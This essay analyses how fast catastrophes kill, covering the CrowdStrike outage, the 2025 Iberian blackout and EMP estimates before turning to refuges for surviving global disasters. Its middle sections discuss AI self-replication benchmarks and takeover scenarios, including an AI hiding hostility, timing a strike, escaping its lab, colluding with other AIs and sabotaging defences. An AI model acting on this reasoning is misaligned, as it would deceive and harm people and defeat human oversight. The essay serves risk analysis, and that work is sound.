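In July 2024 a fault reached far more computers without multiplying. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers' Windows computers an update that made them crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline throughout that period were not affected.

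Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions to nearly 1,100 computer services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of those services weren't used for patient care or couldn't be classified.

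Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't revive those that had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' computers, were online by 24 July. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that about 99 percent were online by 29 July. Both figures compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update, so they seem to include computers that never crashed, which would make the recovery look faster than it was.

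CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once. It promised to try such updates on a small group of computers first, which would give its engineers a chance to notice a fault before it reached millions.

### 27 seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 spread even faster. According to a preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators, the first power plants disconnected in southern Spain at 12:32:57, and the grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal within 27 seconds.

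ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a chain reaction of rising voltage. To protect their equipment, power plants disconnect automatically if the voltage gets too high. But some of the plants that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher for the rest. Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, 928 megawatts more were lost in several provinces.

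Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand. About 58 percent was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Automatic systems then began cutting off customers, which helps when a grid has too little power but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

The investigators found several causes. Many wind and solar plants weren't set up to respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did less to control voltage than the rules required. Spain also let the voltage run close to the level at which plants disconnect. Half an hour earlier, operators had calmed swings in the flow of power, but this also raised the voltage, which stayed within its normal range.

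Automatic protection cut the main lines from Spain to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. This separation protected neighbouring countries while Spain and Portugal lost power. A small part of France also lost power briefly, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

Those neighbours then helped Spain and Portugal recover. Engineers restored a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco about 20 minutes later. Most power plants need electricity to start, so engineers also used hydroelectric plants in Spain that can start without it. Two Portuguese plants with the same ability started at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. The main grid was complete again in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at about 04:00, according to ENTSO-E. Restoring the Spanish grid took about two thousand times as long as its collapse,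 and would have taken longer if France and Morocco had also lost power.

### Why the deaths come later

The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout affected about 55 million people, and the authorities attributed eight deaths to it. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trace four of the eight to fires or fumes from substitutes for electricity, such as candles and generators. They looked for deaths that officials had missed by comparing total deaths with the number expected on those dates.

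They found no clear increase in deaths on the day itself in either country. In Spain, about 167 more people than expected died over that day and the next two (plausible range 28 to 300), or roughly one in every 290,000 people. The increase was no longer clear over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, but the range was from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

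Mild weather probably helped. After a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days, although the storm itself may have caused some of the increase.

In the notation used earlier, the blackout made the moment of exposure, E, almost the same for everyone. The delay before death, D, has two parts:

D = S + B

S is how long a person's reserves last and B is how long the person can live without them.

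For some patients, both parts are very short. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, report that portable oxygen machines can run on batteries for two to eight hours, but the larger home machines usually have no battery. During the blackout, patients had to use spare cylinders or get to a hospital with a generator. At least one person died when a home ventilator failed. Most filling stations couldn't pump fuel, and mobile phone masts worked only until their backup power ran out, so some people couldn't call an ambulance. No ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout.

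A longer outage would use up bigger reserves. These figures are rough and vary a great deal from place to place.

| What people lose | Typical reserve | How long people last without it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen at home | 2 to 8 hours of battery, plus any spare cylinder | Minutes to days, depending on the illness |
| Hospital treatment | One to several days of generator fuel | Minutes for some patients on ventilators, a week or two for most on dialysis |
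| Piped water | About a day in tanks and water towers | About three days with nothing to drink |
| Food | Several days in shops, a week or more in many homes, months in grain stores | One to two months |

Most people in cities would run short of water first. They could drink from rivers and ponds, which would prevent death from thirst but spread disease, especially once sewage pumps stopped. Deaths from disease would come over days and weeks.

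Fuel determines how long many of the other reserves last, because it runs hospital generators, water pumps and delivery trucks. American hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store 96 hours of fuel. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but much of that is crude oil, which refineries can't process without power.

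Starvation kills more slowly. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 lived between 46 and 73 days without food. If every power grid in the world failed permanently, the people who died in the first few hours would be a tiny share of humanity, but far more could die over the following months.

### Would nine in ten Americans die?

The best-known estimate of those later deaths concerns an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. It can damage electronics and power equipment over a very large area, and a severe solar storm could have some of the same effects on a grid. Pry (2014), who had worked for the congressional EMP commission, told a House subcommittee that such an event could kill "9 of 10 Americans" through starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

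The 90 percent figure seems to come from William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book at a July 2008 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). In the novel, 90 percent of Americans are dead after a year. Only 25,000 people are left in New York City, according to the longer quotation in High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016). William Graham, who chaired the commission, thought the figure was about right, because a rural economy could probably support around 30 million people.

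Another member, the physicist Lowell Wood, said the commission estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year. Tens of millions could mean from about 6 to 30 percent of the US population at the time. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes him as adding that most Americans would die, because they would have only what the country had in the 1880s.

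The comparison with the 1880s doesn't support the 90 percent figure either. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, about a sixth as many as in 2008. Those people had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, which most Americans now lack. But modern Americans would start with far more food. At 2,100 calories a day, feeding everyone in the country for a year would take about 70 million tonnes of corn. American farmers harvest more than 350 million tonnes a year, and about 40 million tonnes are usually left over just before the harvest. Most of the corn is in the Midwest, so survival would depend heavily on whether trucks and trains could still move it.

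In the novel, the pulse disables nearly all modern cars. When the commission tested 37 cars, three stalled, and their drivers could have restarted them. The test may have been too gentle, because the testers had borrowed the cars and tried not to damage them.

Critics also doubt that the whole grid would fail for a year. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, calculated that a single high-altitude explosion could black out several states but not the whole country, and would damage few of the large transformers that take longest to replace. Veterans of the commission replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. Power companies benefit from a low estimate of the damage, because a higher one might force them to pay for protection, but that doesn't show the calculation is wrong.

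The closest real example of a long, widespread blackout is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria cut power to the whole island in September 2017. The last customers waited about eleven months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, or about 0.09 percent of the population, including deaths from the storm itself. But the island received fuel, food and repair crews from outside, and many people left. If a whole country lost power, there would be much less help for each person.

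If nobody could restore any of the grid for a year and little aid arrived, tens of millions of people could plausibly die. Nobody has published a calculation that supports a death rate of 90 percent.

### AI systems that copy themselves

Slammer could exploit only one flaw, so it could spread no further once it had infected the computers that had that flaw. An AI system that copied itself between computers might be able to look for other ways in. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, which measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself in this way. It has 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions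 of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups.

The institute concluded that none of the models it tested was yet a credible threat. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In a report that December, the institute said success rates on its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were simplified, and that a real attempt would mean completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60 percent chance at each of five independent steps, an AI would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time, unless it could retry. The tests also don't measure whether a model would try to copy itself without instructions. AI has improved a lot since early 2025, so the failures then are weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

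Copying a large AI model would also take much longer than copying a worm. The Slammer worm fitted into 404 bytes, while a large model can take up about a terabyte, roughly two and a half billion times as much. Sending a terabyte takes over two hours at one gigabit a second. If the number of copies doubled at that pace, growing from one to a million would take nearly two days, and each copy would need specialised chips that few computers have. Large data centres have much faster connections, so the supply of chips would probably limit the number of copies there more than transfer time would.

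## The argument that an AI system would strike suddenly

An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers would still need a way to kill people, and diseases, machines and drones all take time to make and spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a superintelligent AI would do this work in secret and attack only when it was almost certain to win, so people would notice nothing until they died.

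### Everyone in the same second

Yudkowsky described such an attack in an online discussion in 2021 and again in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In his example, the AI gets people to unknowingly help it make the first microscopic machines. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, drift around the world and enter people's bodies. When a timer goes off, everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

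Yudkowsky imagined the attack taking one second because a visible attack would give somebody a chance to respond in a way the AI hadn't foreseen. One reader asked how the machines could reach a person in the middle of a national park. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI replied that there could be enough of them in the air for everyone to take in many. The AI would then have to decide whether reaching the South Pole station, every cruise ship and every submarine was worth the delay, so a few people might survive the first second even in this scenario.

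Yudkowsky offers the example as a lower bound on how badly people should expect to lose, not as a prediction that an AI would use these machines. He reasons that if a human can think of a plan that would work, a more capable AI could do at least as well, perhaps in a way nobody has imagined. That is a fair reply to critics who attack only the details. But the argument holds only if the plan really would work, and nobody is close to building machines like these. It also addresses who would win, not how quickly, and an AI with a better plan might prefer one that took years.

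### Hours in one story, years in another

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the one where everyone dies, an American AI called Agent-5 wins the trust of its company and the government by being extremely useful. At the end of 2027, people lose their last plausible chance to keep control. A year later, factories that Agent-5 directs are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a successor, Consensus-1, and present the merger to their governments as a peace deal.

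For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. It then decides that people are in the way. It silently infects almost everyone and triggers the infections in the middle of the year. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines. The attack comes two and a half years after people lost control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that guessing the strategy of such an AI is like guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

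Yudkowsky tells a far slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from its company while it still needs people to run the power stations and chip factories. Its goal is a disease that will let it choose whom to save. The disease seems mild at first but later causes cancer, and it spreads around the world before anyone understands this. Sable's smaller copies then design treatments for individual patients.

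In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of humanity is dead six months after the outbreak. The cancers come back a year later, and robots replace workers as they die. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a video of the story, confirms that the pandemic comes in several waves. Sable does not learn to redesign itself and become superintelligent until three years after it left the laboratory. It then either kills the remaining people deliberately or lets them die as its power plants boil the oceans and its solar panels block the sun.

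| | Yudkowsky's example | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people notice beforehand | Nothing | A booming robot economy | A pandemic, which they blame on a researcher |
| How long most of the deaths take | About a second | Hours | Years |
| What keeps the AI running afterwards | Machines that copy themselves | Robots it has already built | Surviving workers, then robots |

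Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending of their story is a prediction. Still, Yudkowsky, who is best known for the one-second scenario, has also written one that takes years. The main difference between the two scenarios is whether the AI still needs people.

### The argument step by step

The case for a sudden attack depends on five claims:

1. An AI system becomes far more capable than people.
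2. Its aims conflict with theirs.
3. It might lose an open conflict, so it waits.
4. While it waits, it prepares the means of killing without anyone stopping it.
5. Those means reach nearly everyone at about the same time.

The first two claims are reasons to expect a conflict, but only the other three are reasons to expect it to be sudden and short. If one of those three is false, the AI might still win, but more slowly and with more warning.

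### How far ahead the AI would be

Yudkowsky's favourite example of rapid learning is AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In his book with Soares, a fictional AI called Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. AI in Context quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts.

But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of perfectly realistic games. An AI developing a disease or microscopic machines would still have to wait for real experiments, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much time better planning would save.

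Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, agrees with much of Yudkowsky's warning. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from people, possibly with no clear alarm beforehand. But he thinks the microscopic machines come too early in Yudkowsky's story. Before any AI could defeat humanity with them, he expects that weaker AI systems would either have killed people in more boring ways, so the sudden attack would come too late to matter, or have greatly advanced human research, so the attack would face much better defences.

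Yudkowsky expects a more sudden change. He thinks an AI that gets good enough at improving itself will quickly become far more capable than any other, including the weaker systems Christiano is counting on. AI has improved very fast since their argument, but many companies have advanced at once, which fits Christiano's view somewhat better. This progress doesn't settle what would happen once an AI could do all the research itself.

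### Why it would want to kill anyone

In *AI 2027*, a company first trains its AI to be helpful and honest, then rewards it mostly for finishing difficult tasks. The AI gradually comes to care more about success, knowledge and influence than about its instructions. The research group AI Impacts points out in an essay that an AI might not have long-term goals. An AI without them would have less reason to seek power or to kill people who stood in its way.

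A person could also give an AI hostile aims. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad worries among experts, that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. An attacker who wanted to survive would need a weapon that spared at least one group of people, and an infection or a swarm of replicators might not.

Conflicting aims don't automatically lead to killing, either. Yudkowsky replies that people could build a second superintelligent AI, which might be a serious rival, and that killing them would be the easiest way to prevent this. But an AI that already controlled every chip factory and large data centre could prevent it without killing anyone. Consensus-1 is in roughly that position by 2030. It kills people because it wants their land, but it could acquire that land gradually over a decade.

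### How long it would wait

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that conceals its hostility while its chance of victory rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9999 percent. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of its reach while it waits, so it attacks once those galaxies are worth more to it than any further improvement in its odds. People might spend a whole week unaware that they had already lost.

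This works only if waiting is safe. Let p be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now, p′ its chance if it waits another month, and x the chance that people find out and stop it during that month. Waiting helps only if

(1 − x) × p′ > p

| Improvement from waiting a month | Largest risk of being stopped that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | About 9% |
| 99% to 99.9% | About 0.9% |
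| 99.9% to 99.99% | About 0.09% |

Each extra nine in an AI's chance of success, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, is worth a month's wait only if that month is ten times safer than the one before. An AI might do better to attack at 90 percent if it has ten thousand hidden sites, or if a competitor is about to switch on a rival AI. Yudkowsky accepts that a rival would make an AI act sooner. He also accepts that a young AI might try to escape too early and get caught, though he thinks a sensible one would rather wait.

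An AI that is caught working against people may not be stopped. In *AI 2027*, researchers discover signs that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them. A whistleblower tells *The New York Times*, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the AI because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese company is only two months behind. This is one of the more believable parts of the story. If people react like that, x stays small even when the AI is bad at hiding.

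### The industry it would need

The essay from AI Impacts makes probably the best objection to the idea that an AI would attack suddenly in the near future. AI systems run on electricity from grids that people maintain and on chips that last about five to seven years. Replacing the chips takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and engineers have never written down much of the necessary knowledge. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would therefore also destroy itself. It could first test whether it could run power stations and chip factories alone, but people would notice such a test much more easily than they would notice the AI lying.

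One reader complained that the essay doesn't try hard enough to solve these problems from the AI's point of view. The AI's existing chips, for example, would last for years, and it could use that time to learn to make new ones, but only if it had robots and a power supply that didn't depend on people from the first day.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could survive and grow without any human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robots, forecast when such a population will exist. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, expects it to take about fifty years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

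Lee is pessimistic partly because delivery robots worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He thinks that once there is a prototype robot with all the abilities of a human body, it would take another 10 to 20 years to make cheap, reliable ones by the hundred million. He also says that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of what those workers know, because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

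Lee says at one point that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers. If companies make 10,000 humanoid robots a year now and double their output every year, they will have made 30 million in about twelve years and a billion in about seventeen. *AI 2027* reaches 30 million sooner because its factories are already making a million a month at the end of 2028. If output doubled every year after that, they would make about 30 million more by the time of the attack, which might just be enough to replace the workers Lee describes. Cotra also thinks that biological or microscopic machines could make humanoid robots unnecessary, in which case these estimates wouldn't apply.

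An AI that still needed some people could try to spare only them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand humans, wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces, might be enough to supplement millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because somebody has to be at each mine and telephone pole. Even 80 million workers would be only about one percent of humanity, so the need for labour might prevent extinction but not the death of most people. But sparing the right one percent, along with whoever feeds them, is much harder than killing indiscriminately, and Sable needs a disease, a treatment and several years to do it.

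All this industry would be hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that it might have to grow as large as the whole world economy, with robots and data centres able to survive retaliation. Consensus-1 avoids this problem by building its factories openly, with land from governments and trillions of dollars from investors, and concealing only their purpose. This is a better solution than secrecy, but it takes years, and people could refuse to cooperate at any point in the early ones.

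In August 2026 METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company's computers. The incident shows that AI systems can coordinate without permission, but not that they could secretly prepare to kill people.

### If defenders have advanced AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the last step but accepts the rest of the scenario for the sake of argument. In the scenario, AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are hardly better protected from disease than they are today. He thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by then, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in our buildings.

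Buterin estimates what such measures could do to a disease that spreads through the air. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that quickly told people they were infected might cut it by 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplying these gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He gives the range as 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles is usually estimated to infect about 12 to 18 others. Dividing that number by 18 gives 1 or less, so outbreaks would stop growing, but dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would die out with either reduction.

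The factors also hold only if the protection is nearly everywhere. If the cleaner air reaches only the places where half of infections happen, it cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the total reduction falls from a factor of 18 to about 7. That is still enough to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3.

Buterin also proposes that machines continuously check the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which would make it much harder for an infection to reach everyone unnoticed. He admits that his measures don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, but he doesn't think either could produce the same clean, sudden victory. Defenders may not need to be able to stop an attack completely, because an AI that already runs most of the world has a lot to lose, and a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

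He says none of this would work if Consensus-1 controlled all the local forces that protect people, could hack all their defences at once, or had persuaded everybody that defence is unnecessary. He thinks hacking is the less serious worry in the long run, because programmers with very capable AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He argues that a hundred million copies of an AI could write secure code for the systems that keep people alive if the AI were really superintelligent.

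### Whose side the other AIs are on

Kokotajlo's main answer, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), is that nobody in his story has a friendly superintelligent AI. He writes that the leading systems are all hostile and would sabotage any defence that mattered. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued in that discussion that if every defensive technology comes from AI and the best AIs are allied with each other, they can fail to invent the crucial one or produce a poor version of it.

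Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, thought people could catch AIs holding back good defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would agree on what the pattern meant, since the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out only those that would stop it.

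They also disagreed about how far behind a hostile AI a friendly one could be without losing. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too far. Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years whoever does it, so a six-month delay shouldn't matter much. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added that several hostile AIs might work together and divide the spoils. Someone else suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people against the others, but people would have no way to make it keep its promise afterwards.

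*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a stronger objection. It argues that simple AI systems could fix superficial weaknesses in the world's computers, but that an AI able to secure those computers so well that a superintelligence couldn't find a gap would almost surely be dangerous itself. Yudkowsky also asked why, if defence keeps pace with attack, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged.

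This objection is strongest against defences that need constant help from a superintelligent AI. Air filters don't need that help, people could design and install them before any such AI existed, and they would be hard to turn against their owners. Measures that people could put in place early are therefore a better answer to the objection than the wearable vaccine printers that Buterin imagines for 2030.

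Both men agree that defenders would do better if superintelligence came later. Kokotajlo also concedes that the real ending would probably be much less clean than the one in his scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine a messy war instead, though he thinks people would probably lose it. But a messy war could last weeks or years, and it would give many people warning that they don't get in *AI 2027*.

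### Losing control without an attack

Other writers think a slower catastrophe is the greater danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an accumulative one. In the second, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken the institutions that help a society recover, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

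*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues instead that humans could permanently lose their influence, and possibly go extinct, without anyone planning it or any AI hiding anything. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills all of those roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to object. Each company or government that replaces people may only be trying to keep up with its rivals.

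Critch and Tsimerman sort their stories by who, if anyone, intends to kill everybody, which allows for disasters that nobody intends. Such a disaster would probably kill people over years through hunger, pollution or neglect, so a refuge stocked for a few months wouldn't help much. People would have far more time to notice that something was wrong, but no obvious moment to act.

The slow and sudden accounts can also be combined. In *AI 2027*, most of what happens between 2028 and 2030 is gradual disempowerment. People hand over their jobs, their factories and finally their armed forces, and the AI attacks when they have nothing left to resist with. If Kulveit is right, much of this handover could happen with an AI that wasn't plotting anything, and a hostile one could then take advantage of it.

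### Fast progress and fast attacks

Sudden progress in AI and a sudden attack by an AI could each happen without the other, though people often treat the attack as the natural result of the progress. Sable's progress is very fast, but the deaths still take years. An AI that had improved slowly over decades could wait for decades and then attack in an afternoon. Fast progress does make a fast attack more likely, because it gives people less time to install defences and may leave one AI far ahead of any that could help them.

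Most forecasts concern only how fast AI will advance. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, without giving a date for the end of humanity. A few months later, in 2026, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, moved his middle estimate for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Neither change is evidence about whether an attack would take hours.

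Forecasts of deaths aren't much more helpful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with good forecasting records about risks up to 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 3 percent among the AI specialists and 0.38 percent among the forecasters. The institute also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, so forecasters could give the same answer whether they expected the deaths to take one second or four years.

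Cotra's forecast is the most relevant to the speed of an attack, because an AI that can't survive without people has a strong reason not to kill everyone quickly. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra calls self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years. But this is a forecast of when an AI could kill everyone and survive, and the AI would still need a way to reach everyone at once.

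## How a refuge must work when there is no warning

If a catastrophe reached most of the world within hours, hardly anyone would have time to get to a refuge, so a refuge could reliably protect only the people already living in it.

### Getting there in time

A refuge that people have to travel to works only if

W > A + J

where W is the warning time, A is how long the alarm takes to reach them and J is the length of the journey. If officials managed to warn Americans ten minutes into a Russian missile's 30-minute flight, someone driving at 60 km an hour could cover about 20 km before it landed, provided the roads were clear. On foot they could cover less than 2 km. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, raises the same concern about the bunkers that the American government built for its own leaders, who would hear the alarm first.

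A refuge close to a city would shorten the journey, but it would also be closer to likely targets and to desperate people trying to get in. The philosopher Karim Jebari wants refuges as far from population centres as possible (Jebari 2014, in *Existential Risks*), which would make them harder to reach in time.

An unfinished refuge doesn't help either. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives an example for a settlement in space. It assumes a 1 percent chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next century, and a 90 percent chance that the settlement would survive if that happened. The settlement would lower the chance of extinction by 0.9 percentage points if it were self-sufficient from the start, but by only 0.63 points if it took 30 years to become so. Jehn (2026) thinks some catastrophes would give warning, but probably not enough for anyone to start a refuge on Earth after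 learning what was coming.

If a disease had a long hidden phase, people would have months to travel to a refuge but would not know they needed to. By the time they heard of the first deaths, many would already be infected and could bring the disease into the refuge. This is Jebari's main reason for keeping a refuge occupied at all times.

### What the refuge must provide

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) gives the fullest list of requirements. A refuge should be self-sufficient and isolated from the catastrophe and its aftermath. People should live in it continuously, because nobody can predict when it will be needed, and there should be enough of them to repopulate the world. They need a way to monitor conditions outside, and seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding. The refuge should also be secret, accessible to people who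 aren't yet inside, desirable enough that people will agree to live there, and pleasant to live in.

Accessibility conflicts with secrecy and isolation, because a secret refuge is hard for latecomers to find and letting them in would weaken its isolation. Of these requirements, accessibility matters least when there is no warning.

For Baum and his co-authors, the "gold standard" for a refuge is surface-independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. According to *Islands as refuges for surviving*, an island only partly qualifies because ships and aircraft can still reach it.

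The occupants of a surface-independent refuge can store food, grow it, or make it chemically. Stored food takes up space. Plants also freshen the air but may make the refuge less independent of the surface. Making food chemically uses less energy than growing it, but the food may not taste as good.

Storing enough food is probably more practical than it sounds. One person needs about 210 kg of corn a year to get 2,100 calories a day. For 30 years, 150 people would need about 950 tonnes, which would fill roughly half an Olympic swimming pool. They would also need other foods, because people can't stay healthy on corn alone, and much of the store would have to keep for decades.

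Growing the food underground takes far more equipment. A person's food provides about 100 watts, averaged over the day. If lamps and crops together turned 2 percent of the electricity they used into food, each person would need 5 kilowatts, and 150 people would need 750 kilowatts. Jebari thinks only a small nuclear reactor could supply enough power for decades. His example, Toshiba's 4S, is designed to run for 30 years without refuelling, but nobody has built one.

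Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, and a reactor typically gives off about twice as much waste heat in producing it. The refuge would have to get rid of more than 2 megawatts of heat or it would become too hot to survive in. Sending the heat to the surface would weaken the refuge's isolation and might reveal its location. Baum and colleagues also consider piping it into the surrounding rock, building near running groundwater, and building inside a glacier. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the pipes would have to spread it through a large volume. Ice absorbs much more heat as it melts, but 2 megawatts would melt about 200,000 cubic metres a year, so the refuge would gradually melt the glacier around it.

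Cost is the main obstacle to putting a refuge in space. Jebari starts from an estimate of $35 billion for a lunar base for four people, plus about $7 billion a year to run it. At that rate, a base for 80 people would cost $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year. For an underground refuge, he uses the price of an American missile submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost less than 3 percent as much to build as the lunar base. Both estimates are rough, because a larger lunar base might cost less per person and a submarine doesn't have to feed its crew for decades.

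Baum and co-authors suggest adding refuges to space missions that would go ahead anyway for science, politics or business. That would spread the cost of rockets and landing sites. But a research station can work well with regular deliveries from Earth, and to serve as a refuge it would have to manage without them.

### How many people, and which

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson imagines secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. He assumes that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living near one another, and points to genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. He thinks it might take thousands if survivors were scattered across the world and couldn't meet.

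Jebari cites some of the same research for a minimum of 80. He recommends an average of 150 per refuge because the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that a person can maintain about that many stable social relationships. But when Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis behind that estimate in 2021, they found a range so wide, from 4 to 520 by one method, that they thought it pointless to give any single number.

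The genetic argument is easier to check. In a group of N people who all have children, the share of the original genetic variety left after g generations is, on average,

(1 − 1/(2N))^g

A group that stayed at 100 people for ten generations would keep about 95 percent of its initial genetic diversity, while a group of ten would keep only 60 percent. So 100 people should be enough genetically if their numbers soon start to grow.

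But the studies of Polynesia and the Americas probably make small groups look safer than they are. They estimate how many founders would account for the genetic variety in later generations, and the real groups were probably larger. They also omit any groups of 70 that died out, because those groups left no descendants for geneticists to study.

Even smaller groups can sometimes survive, as one did on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with fewer than twenty Tahitians. Ten years later only one of the fifteen men was alive, and most of the others had been murdered. The population still grew to nearly 200 by 1856. The island had good soil and a mild climate, which survivors of a global catastrophe might not have.

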